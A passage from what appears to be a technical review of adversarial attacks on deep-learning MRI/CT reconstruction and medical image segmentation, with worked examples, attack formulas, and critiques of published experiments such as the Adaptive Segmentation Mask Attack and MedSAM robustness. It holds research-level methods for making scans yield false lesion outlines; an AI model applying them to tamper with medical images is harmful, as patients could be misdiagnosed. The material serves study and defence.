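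In practice the attacker chooses the wrong answer by hand. It is a target image, written y_t by analogy with y_LL, such as the clean reconstruction with a lesion erased. The attack then runs as before, with the distance to the target as the loss:

δₙ₊₁ = clip(δₙ − α·sign(∇‖f(z + δₙ) − y_t‖²))

At the clean input the gradient is 2Jᵀ(f(z) − y_t), which is normally nonzero because the target differs from the clean output. This version therefore needs neither a reference image nor a random start. Buğday and colleagues use an attack of this type, with a mask that separates the altered region from the rest of the image.

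Because the network outputs an image, there is no label to flip, and the attacker needs an error measure or a person reading the image to judge success. The distance from f(z) isolates the effect of the attack, whereas the distance from x also includes errors that the network makes anyway. For a targeted attack, the final loss alone is a poor measure of success, because a small altered patch barely affects an average over the whole image. The attacker has to compare the loss inside the patch before and after the attack.

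### A scan with two pixels

Consider a scanner that measures an image of two pixels twice. The first measurement is the sum of the two pixels, and the second is the same sum with the second pixel counted at 90%. Writing matrices row by row, the forward operator and its inverse are

E = [[1, 1], [1, 0.9]]

A = [[−9, 10], [10, −10]]

The reconstruction method is f(y) = Ay and uses no neural network. It computes the second pixel as ten times the difference between the two measurements, and the first pixel as the first measurement minus the second pixel.

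Let the true image be (0.6, 0.4), so the exact measurements are (1, 0.96). Noise adds 0.001 to both, which leaves their difference unchanged, and the reconstruction is (0.601, 0.400), with an error of (0.001, 0). For this linear method the Jacobian is A, and the gradient is 2Aᵀe = (−0.018, 0.020). FGSM with ε = 0.01 therefore lowers the first measurement and raises the second, each by 0.01. The table compares this with two other perturbations that change each measurement by at most 0.01.

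| Perturbation added to the noisy measurements | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.601, 0.400) | (0.001, 0.000) |
| Equal shift, (0.01, 0.01) | (0.611, 0.400) | (0.011, 0.000) |
| FGSM, (−0.01, 0.01) | (0.791, 0.200) | (0.191, −0.200) |
| Aimed at the second pixel, (0.01, 0.009) | (0.601, 0.410) | (0.001, 0.010) |

FGSM changes the measurements by about 1% and halves the second pixel. An equal shift, with the same L∞ norm, does almost no harm.

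In this example, the linear approximation is also badly wrong. The gradient predicts that the squared error will rise by 0.00038, but it rises by 0.076, about 200 times as much. FGSM still finds the worst perturbation here, but it might not with a different clean error. If more noise had left an error of (0.020, 0.019), both derivatives would be positive, FGSM would produce the equal shift, and the error would grow by only 0.01 in one pixel. The basic iterative method with steps of 0.005 would also start in that direction, but the gradient would change sign after the first step and the attack would reach (−0.01, 0.01) after four.

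If the loss compares the attacked output with the clean one, FGSM started from the clean measurements leaves them unchanged, as above. Almost any random start leads to (−0.01, 0.01) or its negative, (0.01, −0.01), which changes the output by the same amount in the opposite direction.

### What a targeted attack can insert

The last row of the table shows the best an attacker can do if only the second pixel is to change. Raising that pixel by t requires changing the measurements by E(0, t) = (t, 0.9t), so with a budget of 0.01, t can be at most 0.01. FGSM moved the pixel by 0.2 with the same budget, but only by also moving the first pixel nearly as far in the opposite direction.

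For an exact inverse, a change d appears in the image only if the measurements change by Ed. An attacker can therefore insert d only if no entry of Ed exceeds ε, so d must barely change the measurements. If the target exceeds this limit, the attack can only approximate it. For example, if the attacker wants to raise the second pixel by 0.1 and leave the first unchanged, the closest perturbation within the budget is (0.01, 0.0045), which raises the second pixel by 0.055 and lowers the first by 0.045.

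The rule carries over to networks only as far as they enforce data consistency. An unrolled network returns an image that roughly agrees with the measurements it received, so any large change has to be one that the measurements barely detect. Saberi and colleagues prove a bound of this type for a common unrolled design:

‖E(x̃ − x)‖₂ ≤ C‖w‖₂

Here x̃ and x are the reconstructions with and without the attack, w is the perturbation in k-space, and C depends on the scan and the network. The bound limits how far the output can change at the recorded positions. But C becomes infinite if some pattern in the image does not affect the recorded data, which is always the case when a single-coil scan skips lines. Their measurements are stronger evidence. When they attacked knee scans, the error was far larger at the unrecorded positions than at the recorded ones.

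A plain U-Net doesn't compare its output with the data, so its design doesn't stop it from adding a detail that is inconsistent with the measurements. The details an attacker can insert then depend on the learned weights. This is also true of any network when the detail consists only of skipped frequencies, because Ed is zero and data consistency has nothing to correct.

### Ill-conditioning as an explanation

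In the two-pixel scan, E almost preserves the information about the sum of the pixels but almost destroys the information about their difference. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular patterns, are 1.95 for a nearly equal change in both pixels and 0.051 for a nearly opposite one. Their ratio, the condition number, is 38. Inversion divides by these factors, so it multiplies the L2 norm of a perturbation by up to 1/0.051, or 19.5. An attack searches for the patterns with the smallest singular values, whereas random noise seldom consists mostly of such patterns when there are many pixels.

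If ill-conditioning is the cause, attacks should become more harmful as the acceleration R grows, even for methods with no learned part. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when they applied FGSM to two classical parallel-imaging methods, whose reconstructions changed little at R = 2 but failed at R = 4. They note that the condition number of a real multi-coil operator depends on the coils as well as on R and is hard to compute, so the evidence for ill-conditioning is indirect.

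Regularisation should reduce the damage but make the reconstruction less accurate. Tikhonov regularisation, for example, adds μ times the squared L2 norm of the image to the least-squares problem, and the solution becomes (EᵀE + μI)⁻¹Eᵀy. With μ = 0.01 in the two-pixel scan, a perturbation of up to 0.01 per measurement can change a pixel by at most 0.042 instead of 0.20. But even without noise, the method now reconstructs the true image (0.6, 0.4) as (0.53, 0.47). It is less sensitive to an attack on the difference between the pixels because it removes most of that difference. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real scans, where stronger regularisation made the reconstruction more resistant to the attack but removed less of the aliasing.

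A network's sensitivity to tiny perturbations can also come from its learned prior, not only from ill-conditioning. When a single-coil scan skips part of k-space, some singular values are exactly zero, so the scan doesn't measure the corresponding image patterns and a learned prior has to supply them. If a tiny perturbation greatly changes those patterns, the prior is the cause. To separate the two causes, an experiment has to attack a classical method on the same scan, or pass the perturbation through the learned and unlearned parts of the network separately.

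### Where the attacker adds the perturbation

*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* adds the perturbation to the full image before a simulated scan and maximises

½‖f(y + Er) − p(x)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

Here r is a perturbation of the full image, p(x) is the image used for comparison, and E is the forward operator. The penalty on r replaces a fixed limit on its size. The search uses gradient ascent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. It follows the gradient itself rather than its signs. It can find a local maximum but is not guaranteed to find the largest one.

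*Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) objects that perturbing the full image hides instabilities caused by ill-conditioning. In its example, the scan multiplies a value by a small factor and the reconstruction divides the result by the same factor. Changing the image by ε therefore changes the output by ε, but changing the measurement by ε changes the output by ε divided by the factor, an amount that grows without limit as the factor approaches zero.

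For the zero-filled image the effect is stronger still. An exact reconstruction from it is (EᴴE)⁻¹z, so it divides by each singular value twice. For the pattern that the two-pixel scan detects least, exact inversion amplifies a perturbation as follows, where σ is the smallest singular value:

| Perturbation added to | Amplification | In the two-pixel scan |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 | 1 |
| Measurements | 1/σ | 19.5 |
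| Zero-filled image | 1/σ² | 381 |

The same method therefore looks perfectly stable or extremely fragile depending on where the perturbation is added. An attack on the full image also tests something different from the other two. The perturbed image x + r could show a slightly different patient, in which case a good reconstruction should show r. The attack therefore reveals a fault only if the output changes by much more than r.

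With several coils, an attacker can convert a perturbation r of the zero-filled image into one of the measurements. When the measurements outnumber the pixels, infinitely many perturbations w satisfy Eᴴw = r. Saberi and colleagues take the smallest in the L2 norm:

w = E(EᴴE)⁻¹r

The perturbation is non-zero only at positions that the scanner recorded, so the attack is at least physically possible. Zhang and colleagues' version of the formula inverts EEᴴ, which has no ordinary inverse when there are more measurements than pixels. With a pseudoinverse, the two formulas agree. With one coil and skipped lines, EᴴE has no inverse either. A pattern of signs on the zero-filled image then usually includes some of the skipped frequencies, so no change to the recorded data could have produced it.

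The conversion also shows that a tiny perturbation of the zero-filled image can correspond to a large perturbation of the measurements. In the two-pixel scan, the zero-filled image is (1.96, 1.86). Changing it by (0.01, −0.01), about half a percent, corresponds to changing the measurements by (−0.19, 0.20), about a fifth of their size. Two zero-filled images can therefore look identical even when their underlying measurements differ substantially.

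### Budgets and signs in k-space

Attacking the measurements directly avoids the conversion but makes the budget harder to set. Suppose the strongest value at the centre of k-space is 1 and a value near the edge is 0.0001. An L∞ budget of 0.001 then permits a change of 0.1% at the centre and ten times the signal at the edge. A budget small enough to preserve the signal at the edge would allow almost no change at the centre.

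Saberi and colleagues therefore use an L2 budget in k-space, set to 5% of the L2 norm of the data. This removes the fixed limit on each value, but an attacker can still concentrate the change on weak frequencies. Energy is the square of the L2 norm, so a 5% budget can erase any set of frequencies that together hold at most 0.25% of the energy. One argument for keeping a uniform limit is that, in the usual noise model, noise has the same strength at every position in k-space, so an L∞ budget can be stated as a multiple of the noise level.

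A limit on each k-space value also corresponds poorly to a limit on each pixel. For a 320 by 320 image with one coil, R = 4 and a Fourier transform scaled to preserve the L2 norm, changes of size ε at the 25,600 recorded positions can add in phase and change a single pixel of the zero-filled image by 80ε. If their phases are random, the typical change per pixel is ε/2.

Both k-space and the images computed from it consist of complex numbers, for which "sign" has more than one meaning. Let g be the complex number whose real and imaginary parts are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two parts of an input value. For g = 3 + 4i, the options are:

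- Limit the real and imaginary parts separately to ε. The best change is ε(1 + i), which raises the linearised loss by 7ε. Its magnitude is 1.41ε.
- Limit the magnitude to ε. The best change is εg/|g| = ε(0.6 + 0.8i), which raises the loss by 5ε.
- Change only the real part. The best change is ε, which raises the loss by 3ε.

Two attacks with the same stated ε can thus differ in strength by more than a factor of two, so researchers should state which rule they use. Buğday and colleagues change only the real part of k-space, which further restricts the attacker because the inverse Fourier transform of a real-valued change has equal magnitudes at opposite points around the image centre. Their pseudocode also clips the real part to the range from 0 to 1, which makes sense for the pixels of a photograph. Many k-space values have negative real parts, and the rule would set all of these to zero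 if applied literally, a far larger change than ε permits.

### A least likely class for every pixel

Segmentation networks do produce classes, so the original attacks need fewer changes. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, apply both FGSM and the least-likely-class attack to networks that train with a separate cross-entropy loss at each pixel. Write pᵢ(c|X) for the probability that the network gives to class c at pixel i. The least likely class is then

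y_LL,i = argmin p_i(c|X), taken over all classes c

and the attacker steps down the sum of −log pᵢ(y_LL,i|X) over all pixels. Since each pixel gets its own target, the complete target map need not resemble any anatomy.

With two classes, such as lesion and background, the least likely class is the one the network did not predict. The target map is therefore the clean segmentation with the classes swapped, much like the black-and-white negative in reconstruction. Swapping the target made no difference to the attack's direction in a classifier with a single output, but it does in segmentation, because each input value affects many output pixels and the direction depends on how much weight each pixel gets.

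Let p be the probability of the correct class at some pixel, and s the score of that class minus the score of the other, so that p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Both attacks try to lower s. The untargeted loss −log p has the derivative −(1 − p) with respect to s, and the loss for the other class, −log(1 − p), has the derivative p. These sizes are the weights that the pixel receives in the total gradient:

| Pixel | p | Weight, untargeted attack | Weight, least-likely-class attack |
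|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Correct but unsure | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Already flipped | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The untargeted attack concentrates on pixels that are already wrong and the least-likely-class attack on those that are still right, so the two can move the same input value in opposite directions. Suppose that raising an input value by one unit lowers s by 1 at a correct pixel with p = 0.9 and raises s by 1 at a flipped pixel with p = 0.1. The derivative of the untargeted loss is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The untargeted attack increases its loss, so it lowers the value, which makes the flipped pixel more wrong and the correct pixel harder to flip. The derivative of the least-likely-class loss is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, but that attack decreases its loss, so it raises the value and pushes the correct pixel toward flipping.

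Later research on segmentation identified the same weakness in the untargeted loss for any number of classes. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, give bounds for its gradient with respect to a pixel's K class scores:

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖gradient‖² ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²

Both bounds rise as p falls, so pixels that are already wrong dominate. With K = 2, the lower bound is exact. The loss itself has no upper limit, so a few pixels with a very small p can raise the average while most of the segmentation stays correct.

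Several attacks therefore explicitly change each pixel's weight in the loss. *SegPGD* (2022) splits the loss into one part for correctly classified pixels and another for misclassified ones. It begins with the correct pixels alone and gradually gives more weight to the wrong ones. If it ignored the wrong pixels throughout, a step that flips new pixels could turn earlier ones back to correct, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) explains. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the prediction matches the true label.

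Matyasko and colleagues replace −log p with the loss (1 − p^(1−q))/(1 − q), which multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). For q below 1, the lower bound on the gradient peaks at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 2/3 for q = −1 and 1/2 for q = 0. As q approaches 1, the peak moves towards 0 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Their attack starts with a negative q, to work on pixels the network predicts confidently, and then raises q towards 1.

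With two classes, the least-likely-class loss already shifts the weight in this way. A pixel that has just flipped still has a weight of almost 0.5, which helps keep it flipped, and the weight shrinks as the wrong class becomes more certain. With many classes, this advantage largely disappears. A pixel that has changed from cartilage to bone is already wrong, but if its target is background, the attack keeps pushing it with nearly full weight.

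In two-class segmentation, the least likely class is the correct one wherever the clean segmentation is wrong, so the attack corrects the error. An attacker who knows the true labels can avoid this by targeting the opposite of each label. The attacker should also choose the target once, from the clean image, as Kurakin and colleagues do. Arnab and colleagues describe the target as the least likely class "in each iteration". If that means choosing it again at every step, then once a pixel flips in a two-class attack, its original class becomes the least likely one and the next step pushes the pixel back towards it.

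## Experiments on segmentation networks

Arnab and colleagues tested both attacks on two public image datasets, Pascal VOC, which contains internet photographs with 21 classes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes with 19. With so many classes, choosing the least likely class again at every step probably does little harm to the attack, because a flipped pixel's original class seldom becomes the least likely one. Medical researchers began similar experiments soon afterwards, mostly with FGSM or target masks they chose themselves.

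Almost all of these studies measure damage by overlap. If P is the set of pixels that the network assigns to a class and T is the set that truly belongs to it, the two usual scores are

IoU = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

Intersection over union (IoU) and the Dice score both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They are related by Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.5 is a Dice score of 0.67. Arnab and colleagues also report the IoU ratio, which is the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones. This ratio allows a fairer comparison between networks that differ in accuracy before any attack.

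### Photographs and street scenes

The comparison covers four attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, and the least-likely-class attack in a one-step and an iterative version. Arnab and colleagues kept Kurakin's step size of 1 and his rule for the number of steps, and varied ε from 0.25 to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation becomes noticeable on a screen at about ε = 8. PSPNet, the most accurate network on clean images, started from an IoU of 75.9% on Pascal VOC and 74.4% on Cityscapes. The attacks reduced it to these values:

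| Attack | VOC, ε = 2 | VOC, ε = 8 | VOC, ε = 32 | Cityscapes, ε = 2 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.8% | 29.2% | 21.2% | 46.0% | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Least-likely class, one step | 41.8% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 51.3% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 30.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 25.4% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Least-likely class, iterative | 37.2% | 11.1% | 5.1% | 36.5% | 16.9% | 8.8% |

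Targeting the least likely class did not strengthen the attack on PSPNet and may have weakened it. Results for other networks were mixed. At ε = 8, the iterative least-likely-class attack was stronger than the basic iterative method on six of nine networks for Pascal VOC and on three of six for Cityscapes. On ImageNet, targeting the least likely class had made the attack far stronger. In segmentation, the untargeted attack already left most networks with an IoU below 15%, so adding a target could make little difference.

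More steps did not always make the attack stronger. At ε = 1, the iterative least-likely-class attack did less damage than the one-step version on all nine Pascal VOC networks. The rule for the number of steps gives two steps of size 1 at this ε, and the second step can only leave a pixel at its limit or, if the sign of the gradient has changed, return it to its clean value.

On Cityscapes, one-step attacks were more effective than iterative ones at large perturbation budgets. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same result for the least-likely-class attack on ICNet, a fast network for street scenes. Arnab and colleagues had not expected this, because a one-step attack searches along only one line. They suggest that the lower variety of Cityscapes makes networks more susceptible. The step schedule may also contribute.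 At ε = 32, the iterative attack takes 36 steps of size 1, so a pixel reaches its limit only if at most two steps go the other way, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full 32. But the same schedule worked well on Pascal VOC, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

The least-likely-class attack has a clearer advantage against very confident networks. CRF-RNN is the segmentation network FCN8s with a conditional random field added at the end, a step that encourages nearby and similar-looking pixels to take the same label. It resisted untargeted attacks noticeably better than FCN8s alone. Stronger smoothing did not increase the resistance, so Arnab and colleagues looked at confidence instead. The average probability of the predicted class was 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN8s. Confident, correct pixels contribute little to an untargeted loss. The least-likely-class attack does not have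 this weakness, and the two networks did about equally badly under it, which showed that CRF-RNN's apparent robustness was gradient masking.

As on ImageNet, the iterative perturbations transferred poorly. Arnab and colleagues made examples on Deeplab v2 with ε = 8 and passed them to FCN8s, which kept 65.8% of its clean IoU under FGSM and 84.9% under the iterative least-likely-class attack. Iterative examples made for half-size images also did no measurable harm to the same network at full size. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites Gu and colleagues, who found that attacks transfer less well between segmentation networks than between classifiers.

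Processing the image before segmentation offers similar protection, provided the attacker does not know about it. Random JPEG compression raised Deeplab's IoU under the iterative least-likely-class attack from 15.5% to 47.7%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over ten randomly compressed versions of the image, the IoU fell to 19.7%.

### Medical scans

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) trained three networks to segment structures across the whole brain on MRI. They used 27 scans and kept a fifth of the patients, only five or six people, for testing. They attacked their skin-lesion classifiers with FGSM, but for segmentation they used Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). At each step, DAG takes a set of non-background pixels and computes, for each one, the gradient that raises the score of a chosen wrong class and lowers that of the correct class.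 It then adds the sum of these gradients to the image. DAG uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the paper gives no ε.

They tried three kinds of target mask. One marked everything as background, one gave a small share of pixels a random class, and one enlarged a single structure and left the rest alone. To avoid favouring any network, they made the examples on independently trained models. As a control, they added Rician noise, the type of noise found in MRI images, at a strength that gave the same SSIM as the attacks. The average Dice scores were:

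| Network | Clean | Noise | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

The U-Net and the DenseNet are almost equally accurate on clean scans but differ by 0.21 under attack, which supports the main argument of Paschali and colleagues that ordinary test scores are a poor measure of robustness. They attribute robustness to skip connections, which pass detail directly from early layers to later ones, and to DenseNet's dense blocks. This explanation is less convincing, because the U-Net has skip connections but lost more accuracy than SegNet, which has none. Noise alone accounts for about two thirds of SegNet's loss. The perturbations were also fairly strong. With brightness from 0 to 1, the reported mean squared errors of 0.002 to 0.004 correspond to a typical change of 4% to 6% of the full range.

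Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, used FGSM itself, with ε = 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their data were 38,208 MRI slices of the abdomen, and the networks marked the stomach, the small bowel and the large bowel. All four networks were variants of the U-Net. Wang and Xu trained them with a sum of Dice loss, which is 1 minus the Dice score, and focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that plays down easy pixels. They then ran FGSM with three different losses and measured these Dice scores:

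| Network | Clean | Attack with cross-entropy | Attack with focal loss | Attack with the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, VGG encoder | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| U-Net, ResNeXt-101 encoder | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| U-Net, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| U-Net++, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Attacks using cross-entropy did the most damage to every network, although none of the networks had been trained with it. Wang and Xu give no reason, but the gradients may explain it. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of a pixel by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct class. Under cross-entropy, a pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.1, has about 90 times as much weight in the gradient with respect to the scores as one that the network classifies correctly and confidently, with p = 0.99. Under focal loss,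 it has about 370,000 times as much, so the pixels that the attack still has to flip have almost no influence on it. Dice loss has a related weakness, since its gradient nearly vanishes wherever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

The choice of loss also changes which network looks most fragile, so a ranking based on one attack loss can mislead. Wang and Xu's conclusion that the two most accurate networks were the most vulnerable holds when the attack uses the training loss, but not when it uses cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the U-Net with the EfficientNet-B7 encoder lost 43% of its Dice score, the smallest fall of the four, and the one with the ResNeXt-101 encoder lost 51%. Wang and Xu tested only FGSM, and an iterative attack would probably have lowered all the scores further.

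Unlike the previous two studies, *Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning* separates missed tissue from false alarms in brain tumour scans. Prabhudesai, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained one U-Net on glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, one on slower-growing low-grade gliomas, and one on both. They ran FGSM at nine values of ε from 0.005 to 1 on scans from 39 test patients. All three networks lost sensitivity, the share of tumour pixels they find, but largely kept their specificity, the share of healthy pixels they leave unmarked. Under strong attack, the networks drastically underestimated the size of the tumour.

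The network trained only on glioblastoma was the least robust at high ε, whichever tumour it segmented. At small ε, the differences between the networks were not statistically significant. Prabhudesai and colleagues admit that the highest values of ε may be extreme. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 would let an attacker replace the scan with an entirely different picture.

### FGSM images as training data

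In *Adversarial Attack Driven Data Augmentation for Accurate and Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Pervin, Tao and colleagues (2021) used FGSM to enlarge a small training set. They had 1,285 CT images of colon cancer. They trained a U-Net, made an FGSM version of the images, and trained again on both the originals and the new images. They also tried inverse FGSM, which makes each image easier for the network by subtracting ε·sign(g) instead of adding it.

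Adding FGSM or inverse FGSM images to the training data did not reduce accuracy on clean images. After 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, the IoU was 0.81 for the plain U-Net, 0.84 with FGSM images and 0.90 with inverse FGSM images. But the IoU of the plain network had stayed at 0.50 up to epoch 20, so it may still have been improving at epoch 30. Doubling the data also doubles the number of weight updates per epoch, so part of the gain could come from more training.

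The evidence for better robustness is weaker. Adversarial training raised the IoU under FGSM from 0.60 to 0.77 at ε = 0.1176, and from 0.79 to 0.91 at ε = 0.0012. The 0.91 is higher than the 0.84 on clean images. Label leaking, as on ImageNet, is a possible cause, because FGSM uses the true mask. It is also hard to explain why inverse FGSM, which should help an undefended network at least at a tiny ε, lowered the IoU from 0.81 to 0.77 at ε = 0.0012. An iterative attack would have been a better test, but Pervin and colleagues did not run one.

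### Realistic target masks

No medical segmentation study seems to have run the least-likely-class attack, though a search of this literature could easily miss one. *Non-Local Context Encoder* (2019), which proposes a more robust network for biomedical images, describes the one-step targeted attack in its review of earlier work. Outside medicine, Fischer and colleagues applied the least-likely-class method to segmentation, according to *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*.

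The attack suits medical images poorly, partly because of its target map. The target for each pixel is its least likely class, so with two classes the map is the clean segmentation with its labels swapped. In the data of Prabhudesai and colleagues, tumours fill roughly 6% to 9% of the brain. If a network segments them correctly, the target map would label the other 91% to 94% as tumour and the tumour itself as healthy. Any clinician would reject such a map, and a simple check on tumour volume would detect the error.

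Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, raise the same objection to DAG when it merely makes every pixel wrong, because the resulting shape shows that someone has tampered with the image. The enlarged structures that Paschali and colleagues used as targets avoid this problem to some extent. Ozbulak and colleagues go further and take the target from another patient's correct mask. Their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack works as follows:

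1. Pick a mask at random from the other images in the collection and keep it as the target.
2. Run the current image through the network and find the pixels whose predicted class differs from the target.
3. At those pixels, add up the scores of the target classes and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the image.
4. Add the gradient, multiplied by a step factor, to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the prediction matches the target closely enough.

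The attack ignores pixels whose prediction already matches the target, but rechecks them every round, so a pixel that returns to its old class is included again. The gradient shrinks as fewer pixels remain, so the step factor grows with the IoU between the prediction and the target.

Ozbulak and colleagues attacked two U-Nets. One marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in photographs of the retina, and the other marked skin lesions. They made 1,000 adversarial examples for each version of the attack. In this experiment a high IoU is bad news for the patient, because it compares the prediction with the false mask:

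| Version | Optic disc, IoU with target | Optic disc, L2 change | Skin lesion, IoU with target | Skin lesion, L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels count in every round | 47% | 4.60 | 43% | 11.76 |
| Only mismatched pixels count | 94% | 2.82 | 89% | 4.11 |
| Mismatched pixels, growing step | 97% | 2.47 | 89% | 3.88 |

Dropping the pixels where the attack has already succeeded accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It also makes the perturbation smaller, since those pixels no longer contribute to it.

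Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, and on average they are tiny. But the attack has no fixed limit per pixel, and the largest change to any single value averaged 0.17 for the retina and 0.16 for the skin, which is more than 40 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The results are therefore not comparable with FGSM at a small ε, and they don't show how well the attack would work with a realistic target mask under a strict L∞ limit.

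Later attacks also aim for a plausible output. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022) describes a multi-scale attack by Shao and colleagues that keeps the perturbation small by combining the adaptive mask with gradients from a middle layer of the network. *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* shows how to remove one class from the segmentation mask of a street scene while keeping the scene realistic. The medical equivalent would be a segmentation with only the lesion missing.

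### Promptable models

Much recent work on segmentation builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which marks the object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a click or a box. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes several medical adaptations of SAM, including MedSAM. MedSAM was trained on 1.57 million pairs of medical images and masks from more than ten types of imaging, according to *RobustMedSAM* (2026).

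*Robust SAM* (2025) presents an attack on SAM that works under both point and box prompts. It shows that SAM gets little protection from taking a prompt that the attacker may not control, even though a perturbation computed for one click might fail if the doctor clicks elsewhere or draws a box. The paper also extends the attack to video segmentation with SAM 2 and proposes a defence that retrains only a small number of parameters.

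Some medical models take a written description as their prompt. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tests such models with FGSM and PGD on endoscopy images, skin photographs and heart scans. Dice and IoU fell on all three image types as ε increased, so the models are still vulnerable despite their newer design and text prompts.

The evidence on MedSAM concerns ordinary variations in image quality. *RobustMedSAM* describes the model as fragile to them and aims to make it more resistant to noise, blur and compression artefacts. Such resistance would not establish resistance to an attack. For example, the Dice score of Paschali and colleagues' DenseNet fell by only 0.01 under noise but by 0.19 under the DAG attack.

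### Overlap scores and clinical harm

A low Dice score under white-box attack proves that a harmful perturbation of a certain size exists for that network and scan. If the attack and perturbation budget are the same, the scores allow a rough comparison between networks, but they don't measure how often patients would be harmed. In most of these experiments, the attacker has the network's weights and often the correct mask. *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) calls most attack models unrealistic and instead changes the image's anatomy and appearance until the Dice score falls by a chosen amount.

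The Dice score also doesn't distinguish between missing part of a tumour and including healthy tissue. Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels. A segmentation that misses a third of it scores 0.80, and so does one that finds all of it and adds 500 pixels of healthy tissue. Missing a small lesion can have little effect on the score. If a patient has one lesion of 980 pixels and another of 20, a segmentation that captures the first exactly and misses the second still scores 0.99. Pixel accuracy is even less informative when the structure is small. In the weakest version of the attack by Ozbulak and colleagues, 94% of the pixels matched the false mask of the optic disc, but the IoU was only 47%.

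A larger fall in Dice score does not necessarily mean a more dangerous error. When Paschali and colleagues attacked the DenseNet with an empty map as the target, its Dice score dropped to between 0.42 and 0.60, but the failure is obvious because most of the brain structures are left unmarked. When the target map enlarged one structure, the score stayed between 0.79 and 0.82. This error is easier to overlook and could matter more if a doctor relied on the size of that structure. Neither Paschali and colleagues nor Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice the false maps.

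The consequences of a wrong outline also depend on the disease. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the nature of the networks' errors became clear only when a neuroradiologist examined the outlines. In glioblastoma, a surgeon who relies on too small an outline may leave tumour behind, which makes recurrence more likely. If the outline is too large, doctors may remove or irradiate healthy brain. Doctors often monitor a low-grade glioma for some time before operating, so a later scan may reveal what the first segmentation missed.

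## Experiments that maximise reconstruction error

An attacker who only wants to damage the reconstruction can search for a perturbation that changes it as much as possible, without choosing a target image. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, searched for such perturbations in MRI and CT and concluded that deep learning typically yields unstable reconstruction methods. Classical methods withstood the same perturbations, but some failed in later studies that attacked them directly.

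### Six published networks

The attack is the gradient ascent with momentum described above, which perturbs the full image. With Q for its objective, the search starts from a faint random perturbation r and repeats two updates:

v ← γv + η∇Q(r)

r ← r + v

Here v is the current step, η is the step size, and γ, which was 0.9 throughout, is the share of the previous step that carries over. The search has no stopping rule, so the size of r depends on the number of steps as well as the penalty weight. Antun and colleagues tuned such settings by trial and error for each network. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, the 2019 preprint of the same work, lists penalty weights from 0.001 to 20.

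The researchers also ran two tests that involve no attack. In one, they added playing-card symbols or text to the image, as a stand-in for a small tumour, and checked whether these details appeared in the reconstruction. In the other, they gave the network more measurements than it had in training. A dash in the table means that the main article gives no result for that test.

| Network | Scan and share of data kept | Worst-case perturbation | Inserted details | More measurements |
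|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, one coil, 60% | Noise-like corruption | Recovered | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, one coil, 33% | Severe artefacts | Recovered | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Severe artefacts | Partly blurred | No improvement |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, one coil, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 views | Moderate instability | – | Worse image |
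| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views | – | Lost | Worse image |

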